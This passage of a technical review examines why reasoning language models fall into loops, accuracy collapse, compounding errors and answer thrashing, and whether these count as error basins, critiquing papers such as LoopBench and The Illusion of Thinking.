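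Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million weights on such walks. On mazes with four steps from root to end point, its greedy runs often alternated between start and root. The model reached the goal in only 5.48% of these runs, although choosing an exit at random would succeed 20% of the time. On mazes with two-step paths, where the turn is easier to learn, the model chose correctly and did not loop. The jump had the same probability in both sets of training walks, so the comparison is good evidence that the hard turn caused the loops.

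Some of the greedy runs on the harder mazes eventually left the loop. They could not have done so if the model's probabilities depended only on the current node, but a transformer's probabilities also depend on the growing record of its earlier visits. Even in this simple setting, many of the loops count as traps only because the number of tokens is limited.

The loops became much harder to leave when the researchers replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that alternated between start and root throughout. We can work out what a perfect learner of this mixture would do. An ordinary walk goes from start to root and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After k such rounds, the probability that the text is one of the planted loops is

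0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.21ᵏ)

This is 10% after three rounds and 92% after six. The trained model's probability of jumping back rose toward 1 in the same way, but stayed roughly constant without the planted examples. A small amount of looping text in the training data may therefore be one source of the self-reinforcement that Xu, Liu and colleagues measured.

### Small errors that come back

The divisibility trace does not fit this account well, because the student kept moving forward and made the same mistake each time. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the same kind of maze with a different training walk. That walk picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the end is not the goal. No turn in this walk is hard to learn, since the correct prediction at the start is a probability of 0.2 for each exit.

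The trained model came close to this, with errors of roughly 0.05, but the errors persisted, so an exit that was slightly ahead on one visit tended to be ahead on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the exit that is ahead, however small its lead. With it, the model took its most-visited path an average of 11.84 times per run and reached the goal in 44.43% of runs. When the model sampled at temperatures above zero, that average was at most about 2.1, and it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

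The same exit ranked first on consecutive visits 80.46% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the rankings were unrelated. (This figure is from a corrected version of the paper; the first version had 96.7%.) Copying the exit it had just written could explain only part of the model's consistency, because the second-ranked exit also stayed the same 60.29% of the time, and a greedy run never takes the second choice at the root. Some of the preference must come from how the model processes the maze.

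Training on walks that favoured unvisited paths removed the loops under greedy decoding. In these walks, visiting a path once lowered its probability from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised that of each other path to 0.225. This was enough for the model to reach the goal every time without visiting any path twice.

The two mechanisms can also combine so that a model returns to a path it has already tried without success. Suppose a maze has ten paths, and the training walk takes the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. The student recognises the wrong path it has just tried but cannot tell the other nine apart. It gives the tried path 0.125 and splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among the others, about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding returns to the path that just failed. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on this maze, and it looped much more than one trained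 on a five-path version, where the tried path gets 0.125 and each of the others gets 0.219.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of why repeated attempts can fail to help. It treats a chain of thought as a series of attempts at an n-step solution. After each failure, the model identifies one step as the mistake and makes that step less likely in later attempts. If it identifies only steps in the second half, and every wrong beginning can continue in at least two ways, the chance of a correct first step does not change during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for a 20-step solution. If the model can identify the earliest mistake reasonably often, the number of attempts it needs grows far more slowly with n.

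The student in the divisibility trace had this problem. It ruled out E = 0 but then restarted from the reasoning that contained the error. The proof that search succeeds assumes that a model never resumes from a beginning it has already found to be wrong. Without that assumption, the search could loop forever. Real models violate the assumption often enough to matter. With greedy decoding, Wolf and colleagues found loops in 83% of failed runs on the 2025 AIME for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 52% for one with 7 billion. With nucleus sampling, the shares were 48% and 38%.

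### Numerical loops and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test set called LoopBench to provoke loops, which contest problems cause only incidentally. Its 700 tasks are split evenly among seven types. Three types are calculations to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division, and roots by Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between rods under strict rules), puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce, and route planning. The model is told to write out every step.

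Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which one or more sentences recur. They ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and the commercial models with their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
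| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
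| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, and their rate stayed below 3% in the eight open models without reasoning training. Pipis and colleagues had suggested that such a difference arises because the texts used to train reasoning models contain many restarts and rechecks, which give a model easy steps to repeat.

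The two studies report very different looping rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the earlier study, the model looped in 49% of greedy runs on the AIME. Duan and colleagues found loops on only 2 of the 30 problems from the 2025 contest, and on 5 of 30 when they lowered the temperature to 0.1. The repetition penalty and the different loop criteria probably explain part of the gap. Similarly, some of the commercial models' advantage may come from their default decoding settings.

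### When repeated digits are correct

A numerical loop is not always an error. One sample task from LoopBench asks for √99980001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9999, so the correct answer continues with 700 zeros. If a model uses one token per digit, the correct answer would exceed the 500-token limit and count as a loop. Duan and colleagues say they chose the limit because no task requires more than 500 digits, but this one requires more than 700.

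Most of the numerical loops that models print are real failures. In one task, the open model gpt-oss-20B had to give 1/193 to 250 decimal places. The decimals of 1/193 repeat only after 192 digits, so a correct answer contains one full cycle and the first 58 digits of the next. The model worked through 192 steps of long division and correctly noted that the remainder had returned to 1. When it wrote out the result, it soon began repeating a block of 25 digits and did not stop. It had already produced the digits it needed, so the failure occurred in copying them out.

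Duan and colleagues attribute numerical loops to calculations whose results are periodic. Correct repetition fills the recent text, and the model continues it past the point where it should stop. This may happen with a task like √99980001, but it cannot explain loops in √484967, another of their examples, because that number is irrational and its decimals never settle into a cycle. Ivgi and colleagues' idea that repetition is a fallback seems to fit that case better. A model asked for 360 digits that it cannot work out still has to write something, and it is easiest to repeat recent digits.

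### Problems without a single answer

Duan and colleagues trace statement loops to impasses in which a model can neither solve the problem nor stop. In several of their examples, the impasse is in the problem itself. They print four statement loops at length, and three come from tasks that have no solution or more than one:

- The Tower of Hanoi task requires disks 1 and 2 to move exactly once each. If disk 1 is the smallest, disk 2 would have to land on top of it, which is against the rules. If disk 1 is the largest, disk 2 has to move out of its way and back again, which takes two moves.
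- In a puzzle about 16 logicians at the corners of a four-dimensional cube, opposite corners add up to 34, so the eight pairs total 272. But the numbers on each of the eight cubic faces add up to 68. Two opposite faces contain all 16 corners, so the total would have to be 136.
- A puzzle about twelve liars and truth-tellers has two solutions. Either B, C, G and L are truthful, or A, D, F, G and I are.

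The models had sometimes already identified the flaw in the problem. In the Hanoi trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote that "perhaps the problem is impossible as stated", rejected this because the task said to move the disks, and repeated the loop. Qwen3-32B found both solutions to the truth-teller puzzle, but then inferred that it must have made a mistake because such puzzles usually have one solution. It repeated that inference until the end of the trace.

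These runs are still degenerate, because a useful reply would have reported that there is no solution or that there are two. However, GPT-5 wrote the tasks, and the filtering criteria that Duan and colleagues list do not include a check that each task has a solution. A sample route-planning task is also impossible. Each step changes the sum of the coordinates by 1, and the route has to go from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36 without visiting any point with a sum of 3. If many of the 700 tasks are like this, LoopBench's statement-loop rates partly measure how models handle impossible requests, as the seahorse question did, rather than difficult ones.

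### Going in circles before the words repeat

In both the letter-pairs trace and the divisibility trace, the student returned to the same ideas in new words before it began to repeat itself exactly. Duan and colleagues call this semantic circularity and looked for it in hidden states. For each looping trace, they took these steps:

1. Average the final-layer hidden states of the tokens in each sentence, which gives one vector per sentence.
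2. Sort the vectors into 200 clusters, so that sentences with similar vectors share a label.
3. Plot the sequence of labels and mark the loop onset.

In the traces Duan and colleagues show, from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, the labels began to recur in a regular pattern well before the loop started. If this holds generally, states like the "faltering" one in the earlier example exist, and a test for exact repetition would not yet detect them. They also used hidden states to predict statement loops in advance, with some success and a fair number of false alarms.

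The labels may capture a sentence's tone and role rather than its ideas. For example, one cluster from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B contains "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem. Let me check again." The reasoning that follows these sentences could be new each time. A regular pattern of labels may therefore mean that the model is repeating the same kinds of steps without repeating the same ideas.

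The plots also come only from traces that ended in loops. To learn whether semantic circularity leads to a loop, we would need to know how often it occurs in runs that recover. When the student continued the divisibility trace from its first contradiction at a temperature of 0.7, 19 of 50 runs corrected the mistake. That starting state was already poor, but most likely not in an error basin at a threshold of 0.9.

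### "But", "Wait" and where attention goes

The sentences in these loops often begin with "But", "Wait" or "Alternatively". Such words mark points of high entropy, where the model's next-token distribution is spread over many candidates. Duan and colleagues compared 50 runs that looped with 50 that did not. Just before a loop began, these words were unusually frequent, and the model gave earlier instances of them an unusually large share of its attention. The runs that did not loop had no such peak.

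The comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that words such as "Wait" drive the loop by monopolising attention. A model that is stuck will write "Wait" more often whatever the cause, and the more such words there are in the text, the more attention they will attract in total. An experimenter could test whether the words cause loops by blocking them in runs that are about to loop, or inserting them into runs that are going well, and seeing whether the loop rate changes.

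Once a loop begins, the entropy falls to nearly zero and the hidden states for the same word become almost identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues attribute the loop's persistence to the model's attention pattern. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, most attention goes to the first tokens of the text and to the latest 128. The first tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share regardless of their content. In a loop, the latest tokens are all repetitions, so the model's output depends mainly on text that it has already repeated.

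The same attention pattern appears harmlessly in normal writing, so it can contribute to a loop only after repetition has filled the recent text. Attention to the latest 128 tokens alone also cannot sustain a cycle longer than that, because the previous copy of the next word lies further back. The model would need heads that attend a full cycle back, as induction heads can. Duan and colleagues observed rising attention to repeated text outside the recent window, which fits this, but they did not change the attention pattern to see whether the loop would break.

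### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues report that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues, however, find no significant relation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, and point to R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small distilled model with a total looping rate of only 15%.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Pipis and colleagues compare models within a family, which share most of their training, so a low loop rate in a small model from another family is not evidence against a within-family trend. In their own results, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less (30%) than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (37%), a model about twenty times its size, so differences in training can evidently outweigh differences in size.

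Within families, the results of Duan and colleagues partly support the other side. In the distilled Qwen models, the total falls from 62% to 56% and then 50% as size increases. Statement loops fall from the smallest to the largest model in both Qwen families, from 44.9% to 36.0% in one and from 10.4% to 4.3% in the other. With 700 tasks, the standard error of each rate is at most two percentage points, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

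Numerical loops, by contrast, show no steady trend with model size in the distilled family, and in Qwen3 they become more common as size increases, rising from 18.9% to 26.4%. The larger Qwen3 models may more often attempt hundreds of digits instead of stopping early, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

Larger models within a family probably loop less often when reasoning, and the figures from Wolf and colleagues for contest mathematics are consistent with this. Larger size probably does not reduce looping when a task asks for long strings of digits. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop, however large. This is plausible because loop rates rise with difficulty, but none of the experiments tests it.

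### Newer models

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the commercial ones. The loop rates are therefore not reliable estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

Loops still occur in at least one newer small model. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in many languages, describes "doomlooping" in Qwen3.5-4B. Across the models tested, repetition of four-token sequences rose with the length of the reasoning. Some increase is unavoidable, because a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase. But Qwen3.5-4B wrote long, repetitive traces on the tasks where it performed worst, and reading these traces confirmed that many were loops. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, trained with the same context length of 32,000 tokens, wrote short traces with little repetition on easier tasks and longer traces on hard mathematics.

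## Reasoning that fails without repeating itself

A run can fail without looping, for example by making an illegal move in a puzzle, building on an earlier mistake or wavering between two answers. Researchers have described several such failures as collapses or traps, but they are error basins only if runs from the same state reliably become degenerate and stay that way. A low score isn't enough to show this, because after its first mistake a run might recover, stop, or continue reasoning soundly apart from that one error.

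### Accuracy collapse in puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles and made them larger step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
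- Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers sampled 25 answers from each model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and an answer failed if it contained a single illegal move.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The models' reasoning grew longer with puzzle size until about the point where accuracy collapsed, then became shorter, although most runs were far below the token limit.

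The shorter reasoning is evidence against a basin, because a trapped run would keep producing degenerate text until its budget ran out. These runs stopped and gave a wrong answer. But on the hardest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of its reasoning on it, which is some evidence for a basin. Testing whether it was stuck would require restarting the run many times from the point where it settled on that solution.

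### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. One objection is that, at about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens but the solution for 13 does not. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before this limit, but argues that models deliberately cut long lists short, and cites an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

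This may explain why the answers to large puzzles were short, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves, because abbreviating a list of moves leaves it incomplete without making any of them illegal. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the first error came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Including those cases was a mistake, and the revised study leaves them out, but most of the models had already failed at three pairs. Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the algorithm, but the Apple study tested whether they could carry it out for 32,767 moves.

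*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of output length directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. In ten trials per puzzle size, the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs when the boat held four people, which takes about 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles.

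Evidence on newer models is weaker. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. They report abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. But they define the collapse threshold as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. The paper also lists model sizes that commercial developers have not published, which is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the paper.

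### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes 100 steps without an error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Nothing in this process traps the run, and step 100 is no harder than step 1. This calculation contradicts the view of Utsho and colleagues, who expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and treat a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching.

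In Tower of Hanoi, every extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. The table assumes a constant accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

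The 99% column looks much like the published collapse, even though accuracy per move stays the same throughout. A model with that accuracy would make its first error at move 100 on average, which is about where the real models made theirs with ten disks.

Shojaee and colleagues offer two arguments against an explanation of this kind. One is that models failed at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt contained the algorithm. This doesn't count against accumulating slips, because a model that follows an algorithm can still slip at any step. The test is even weaker for Checker Jumping. The pseudocode in the prompt tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

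The other argument is that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed earlier with greedy decoding, at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling was not the main cause. But a greedy run can still make mistakes, because the top-ranked move may be wrong. More surprisingly, R1 collapsed at four blocks in Blocks World with greedy decoding, whereas with sampling it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks. Loops could explain this gap, since R1's distilled versions often looped in greedy runs on contest mathematics. If the traces did contain loops, this part of the collapse would be a basin that exists only under greedy decoding.

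### Errors that are not independent

Treating errors as independent and equally likely at every step is only a rough approximation. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, 2025) tested leading models on repetitive tasks, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. The share of fully correct outputs fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent, and Hou rejects independence for every model and task in the study.

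Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. Compare the real model with an ideal one that always solves the task. Small flaws in the real model's attention make its final vector differ from the ideal one by an error vector.
2. The model writes a wrong token when the error vector becomes longer than some threshold. An output is therefore fully correct only if the largest error vector of the run stays below it.
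3. This largest error can point in only a few directions, m, because only a few wrong tokens compete with the right one. Its size in each direction varies from input to input and follows a bell curve.
4. If the text consists of many similar tokens, the flaws push in the same direction, so the typical error grows in proportion to the length c.

Accuracy is then the chance that the sum of m squared standard normal variables is below m/(rc²), where r measures the noise. For m = 2 this simplifies to

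accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, a model completes 98% of tasks of length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. If errors were independent and the model still completed 63% at length 100, it would complete 80% at length 50, 40% at 200 and 16% at 400. Accumulating errors produce a plateau, then a steeper fall than independent errors would.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One task was Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels and a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy on this task collapsed as before and followed the formula's curve. For ordinary addition, the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results at all until the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suggest the model had been switching between methods as the numbers grew longer.

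A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, so the fit alone is modest evidence for the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli also report that the data fit about equally well without the assumption that errors push in the same direction. They kept the assumption because it gives values of m that are easier to interpret. They tested the mechanism more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which marks each digit with its place. Its accuracy at multiplication rose above that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the normal prompt. Markers should help if attention goes to the wrong digits, but writing a number as a polynomial also changes the method of calculation, which might explain the improvement instead.

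The threshold in this account is the error size above which the model writes a wrong token, not the edge of a region from which the run cannot return. The scoring counts an output with one wrong digit as a failure, even if every later digit is right.

For the same reason, we can't explain these steep curves by saying that one mistake leads to the next. The probability of a fully correct output is

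P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × P(step 3 right | steps 1 and 2 right) × …

Each factor in the product describes a run that has made no mistake so far. The product therefore leaves out what a model does after an error, unless the error occurs in reasoning that the score ignores, so the accuracy curve can't show whether a run recovers.

### A few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) comes closest to separating the possible causes. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the instructions and the current position. Because no call included earlier moves, errors could not build up in the text.

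In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Such steps appeared for o4-mini starting at 12 checkers per side and for GPT-5.2 at 15, both at low reasoning effort. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest positions in the puzzle.

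A majority vote removes scattered errors, but on a hard step it can make the wrong move more likely to win. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, a vote among 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is right about 2% of the time. This consistent failure resembles a basin, but the model can still succeed from the same position. When GPT-5.2 began a few moves earlier and reached the same positions within one answer, it often solved steps that it failed when the answer started with them.

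Pushkin and Abbé call the result a "no-recovery bottleneck". Part of the irreversibility comes from the procedure, which discards the history, and part from the puzzle. A player can undo any legal move in Tower of Hanoi, but checkers never move backward, so a legal but wrong move can leave a position that nobody could solve. Failing from such a position isn't evidence of an error basin in the model.

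### Telling a threshold from a basin

To distinguish a threshold, which depends on the task, from a basin, which depends on the state a run has reached, an experimenter could cut a failed run just after its first error and continue it many times from there, with the error left in for one set of continuations and corrected for another. If the model is equally accurate on the following steps in both sets, the run has only slipped. If accuracy drops sharply with the error in place, stays low until the budget ends, and recovers only when the error is corrected, the error has moved the run into something like a basin.

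Sorting failures by kind also helps, because the same score of zero can result from a loop in one puzzle and a single mistake in another. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) sorts the failures of two small models trained on such puzzles. In Blocks World, on puzzles like those in training, 67% of the T5 model's failed runs and 81% of GPT-2's ended in loops. In Tower of Hanoi, none did; the failed runs made illegal moves or stopped too soon. Some of these percentages are exact thirds, so they may come from very few runs.

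Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe a better candidate for a basin. They had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at Tower of Hanoi with a shared memory. The pair did worse than a single model and struggled from four disks on. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without end. This looping is persistent, and a program can detect it without knowing the solution. It could be a basin of the two-model procedure, but this remains undecided because the study ran ten trials per puzzle size and did not restart any from the middle of a dialogue.

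Compounding errors and a few hard steps account for most of the accuracy collapse that researchers have measured in single runs, although the collapse looks like a threshold. These runs usually end in a wrong answer instead of continuing.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A threshold does not rule out feedback after the first mistake. Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received new words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary facts, so the task measured only execution.

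In the decisive experiment, the researchers invented histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on a later turn at a fixed position. Every history had the same length, so length could not explain differences in accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models showed the effect too, although they could complete many more turns. The accuracy of reasoning models, however, stayed about the same regardless of how many errors the history contained.

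This is good evidence of feedback, but feedback does not always trap a run in error. Let e be the share of wrong answers in the history and f(e) the chance that the next answer is wrong. The error rate settles where f(e) = e. If f(e) = 0.02 + 0.5e, it settles at e = 0.04. Feedback doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%, but even a run whose history is entirely wrong drifts back toward 4%.

Early mistakes can trap a model at a high error rate only if its error rate depends nonlinearly on the share of errors in the history. Suppose the model errs about 2% of the time while the history is mostly right, but 95% of the time once more than half of it is wrong. Then there are two stable error rates, and a run with enough early mistakes stays at the high one. Constant errors on such a simple task would reasonably count as degenerate output. Experimenters can measure this relationship, f, directly by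 giving the model histories with controlled error rates and checking whether the resulting error rate exceeds the share of errors in the history. The evidence so far does not settle whether models without reasoning have a basin on this task, and reasoning models show no sign of one.

Pushkin and Abbé report the reverse effect. When GPT-5.2 predicted eight moves in a row and got the first one right, it tended to get the rest right too. Some of this may be selection, since a correct first move is more common from easy positions, where the next moves may also be easy.

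### Poor openings

Even reasoning models can fail to recover from a bad start within a single chain of thought. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, tested whether models would correct themselves after a short, poor opening. Accuracy fell by nearly 20%, even though the openings were a small part of a normal solution and left plenty of room to start again. The researchers call this the "Prefix Dominance Trap".

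The name overstates the result. If a model would have solved 60% of the problems from a clean start, it still solves 40% after a loss of 20 percentage points. The poor openings as a group are therefore far from a threshold of 0.9. A wrong final answer also isn't degenerate output.

A drop in average accuracy from 60% to 40% could still conceal a basin. One opening in three might always lead to failure while the others do no harm, or every opening might lower the chance of success a little. Sampling many continuations from each opening and scoring each opening separately would distinguish these possibilities. The divisibility trace that Pipis and colleagues cut at its first contradiction is a milder case, since many of its sampled continuations made progress. We don't yet know whether some openings are much worse.

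### Rumination

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović and colleagues describe a regular structure in R1's chains of thought. The model defines the problem, works through a first solution, reconsiders it in one or more further cycles, and commits to an answer. In the later cycles it often returns to formulations it has already explored, which they call rumination. This uses tokens that could have gone to new approaches. They also found that reasoning helps only up to a point, after which longer chains tend to be less accurate.

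The errors could be causing the extra reasoning rather than resulting from it. A run that finds a convincing answer stops, while one that has gone wrong keeps searching, so the longest chains will fail more often even if no single cycle does any damage. Comparing runs on the same problem removes differences in difficulty between problems, but not this effect.

A short example from a newer model shows how a run can come back to its starting point without an error. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic prints part of a trace in which the model tries to evaluate an integral I. It derives

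I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4)

which simplifies to I = I. The algebra is correct and useless, and the model notes that this is another tautology. If it tries a different substitution next, the return was a normal part of the search. If it keeps deriving the same identity, the run is going in circles of the kind that can precede exact loops. Rumination covers both, so as a category it is undecided. A count of returns to earlier ideas can't settle the matter without the chance that a run will still find something new after each one.

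### Questions with a missing premise

Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, removed necessary information from mathematics problems, so that the right response was to point out the gap. They also used questions that never had an answer, such as a request for the value of a variable with no equation. Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as many tokens as they did for complete problems. Models without reasoning training gave short replies and were better at noticing that something was missing.

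The reasoning models often noticed the missing premise too. Many raised the possibility early in the chain, then went on to reinterpret the question, make assumptions and check them. Models behaved similarly on the impossible puzzles in LoopBench, where they identified a flaw and then rejected their own finding. In both cases the models lack a reliable way to stop, and training only on problems that have an answer would not teach them one.

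A model can reason for much longer than usual without degenerating. A chain four times the normal length may still end by correctly noting that the question is incomplete, and even a chain that ends in an invented value has terminated. Average length also can't distinguish a moderate increase in every run from a few runs that use up their whole budget. The typical run looks more like wasted effort than a basin. It is not known whether particular questions lead nearly every run into a basin, and a simple first measurement would be the share of runs on each question that reach the token limit.

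### Answer thrashing

In the same system card, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which a model switches back and forth between two candidate answers. In the card's example, a problem about the area of a triangle, the model correctly derives S = 24 from −½S = −12 but then writes that the answer is 48. It corrects the mistake, then writes 48 again. After many reversals, it derives 24 once more and gives 48 as its final answer.

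Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems whose training labels were wrong. Training had rewarded the answer 48 for the triangle problem, so the model had apparently memorised a false answer that its own calculation contradicted. When researchers traced the output "48" back through the network, they found a feature that promotes this number and was already active while the model read the problem. The question itself therefore helped push the model toward 48, along with earlier slips in the trace.

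Unlike most cases in this section, the run in this example returns to the same wrong answer after each correction, much as a system returns to an attractor after a disturbance. But this is only one transcript, with parts left out, and the run does end. Anthropic did not observe distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

*Answer Thrashing*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the behavior in about 0.01% of transcripts. That is about 70% lower than for the older Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for that model. In one case, Mythos Preview kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when it had worked out 405 or 810. In another, it repeatedly typed the wrong variable name in a program. In most of the runs, the model eventually recovered and completed the task, but in a few it gave up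 and returned an empty answer.

The low rate shows only that runs seldom enter this state. The recoveries are more informative because they show whether runs leave it. If most do, a typical thrashing state has a capture probability below one half, which is too low for an error basin. A problem with a memorised false answer could be an exception. Anthropic could test this by restarting the triangle trace many times after the first reversal and counting how many runs are still wavering when their budget ends.

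## Hallucination described as a basin

When Claude kept writing 48 for the triangle's area, its repeated reversals showed that something was wrong. Most hallucinations come with no such sign. A model that wrongly names Yangon as the capital of Myanmar writes a fluent sentence and stops. The working definition of an error basin excludes this case because the output is false but not degenerate. If we replace "degenerate" with "false" in the definition, we can still ask whether nearly every run from a state ends in a false answer, and whether runs return to that answer after a disturbance.

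Two papers from April 2026 call hallucination a basin. *Hallucination Basins*, by Cherukuri and Varshney, follows a single token through the model's layers, while *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, by Akarlar, follows whole runs from token to token.

### A ball that shrinks

At each layer ℓ, Cherukuri and Varshney's basin is a ball of radius r around μ(ℓ), the model's average hidden state for uninformative contexts:

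B(ℓ, r) = {h : ‖h − μ(ℓ)‖ ≤ r}

Here h is a hidden state and ‖h − μ(ℓ)‖ is its distance from the centre. The idea is that a model with nothing useful to say about a question falls back to the state it has when it knows nothing at all. The ball traps a token if every layer moves the states inside it closer to the centre. Writing φ for what the layer does to a state, the condition is

‖φ(h) − μ(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ α ‖h − μ(ℓ)‖, with α < 1

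The trapping theorem follows directly. A state that starts within distance r of the centre is within αr after one layer and αᵏr after k layers, so it never leaves that radius. With α = 0.9, twenty layers reduce the distance to at most about 12% of r. Cherukuri and Varshney interpret this as the reason hallucinations become irreversible.

The theorem's conclusion follows entirely from its assumption that the layers contract around μ. The same argument would trap a state in a ball around the average true answer if the layers contracted there. Whether the theorem applies to real models depends on whether their layers contract around μ.

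The paper tries to derive this for cases where attention is spread almost evenly over the text. Its proof arrives at the factor

α = N × (1 + A + F)

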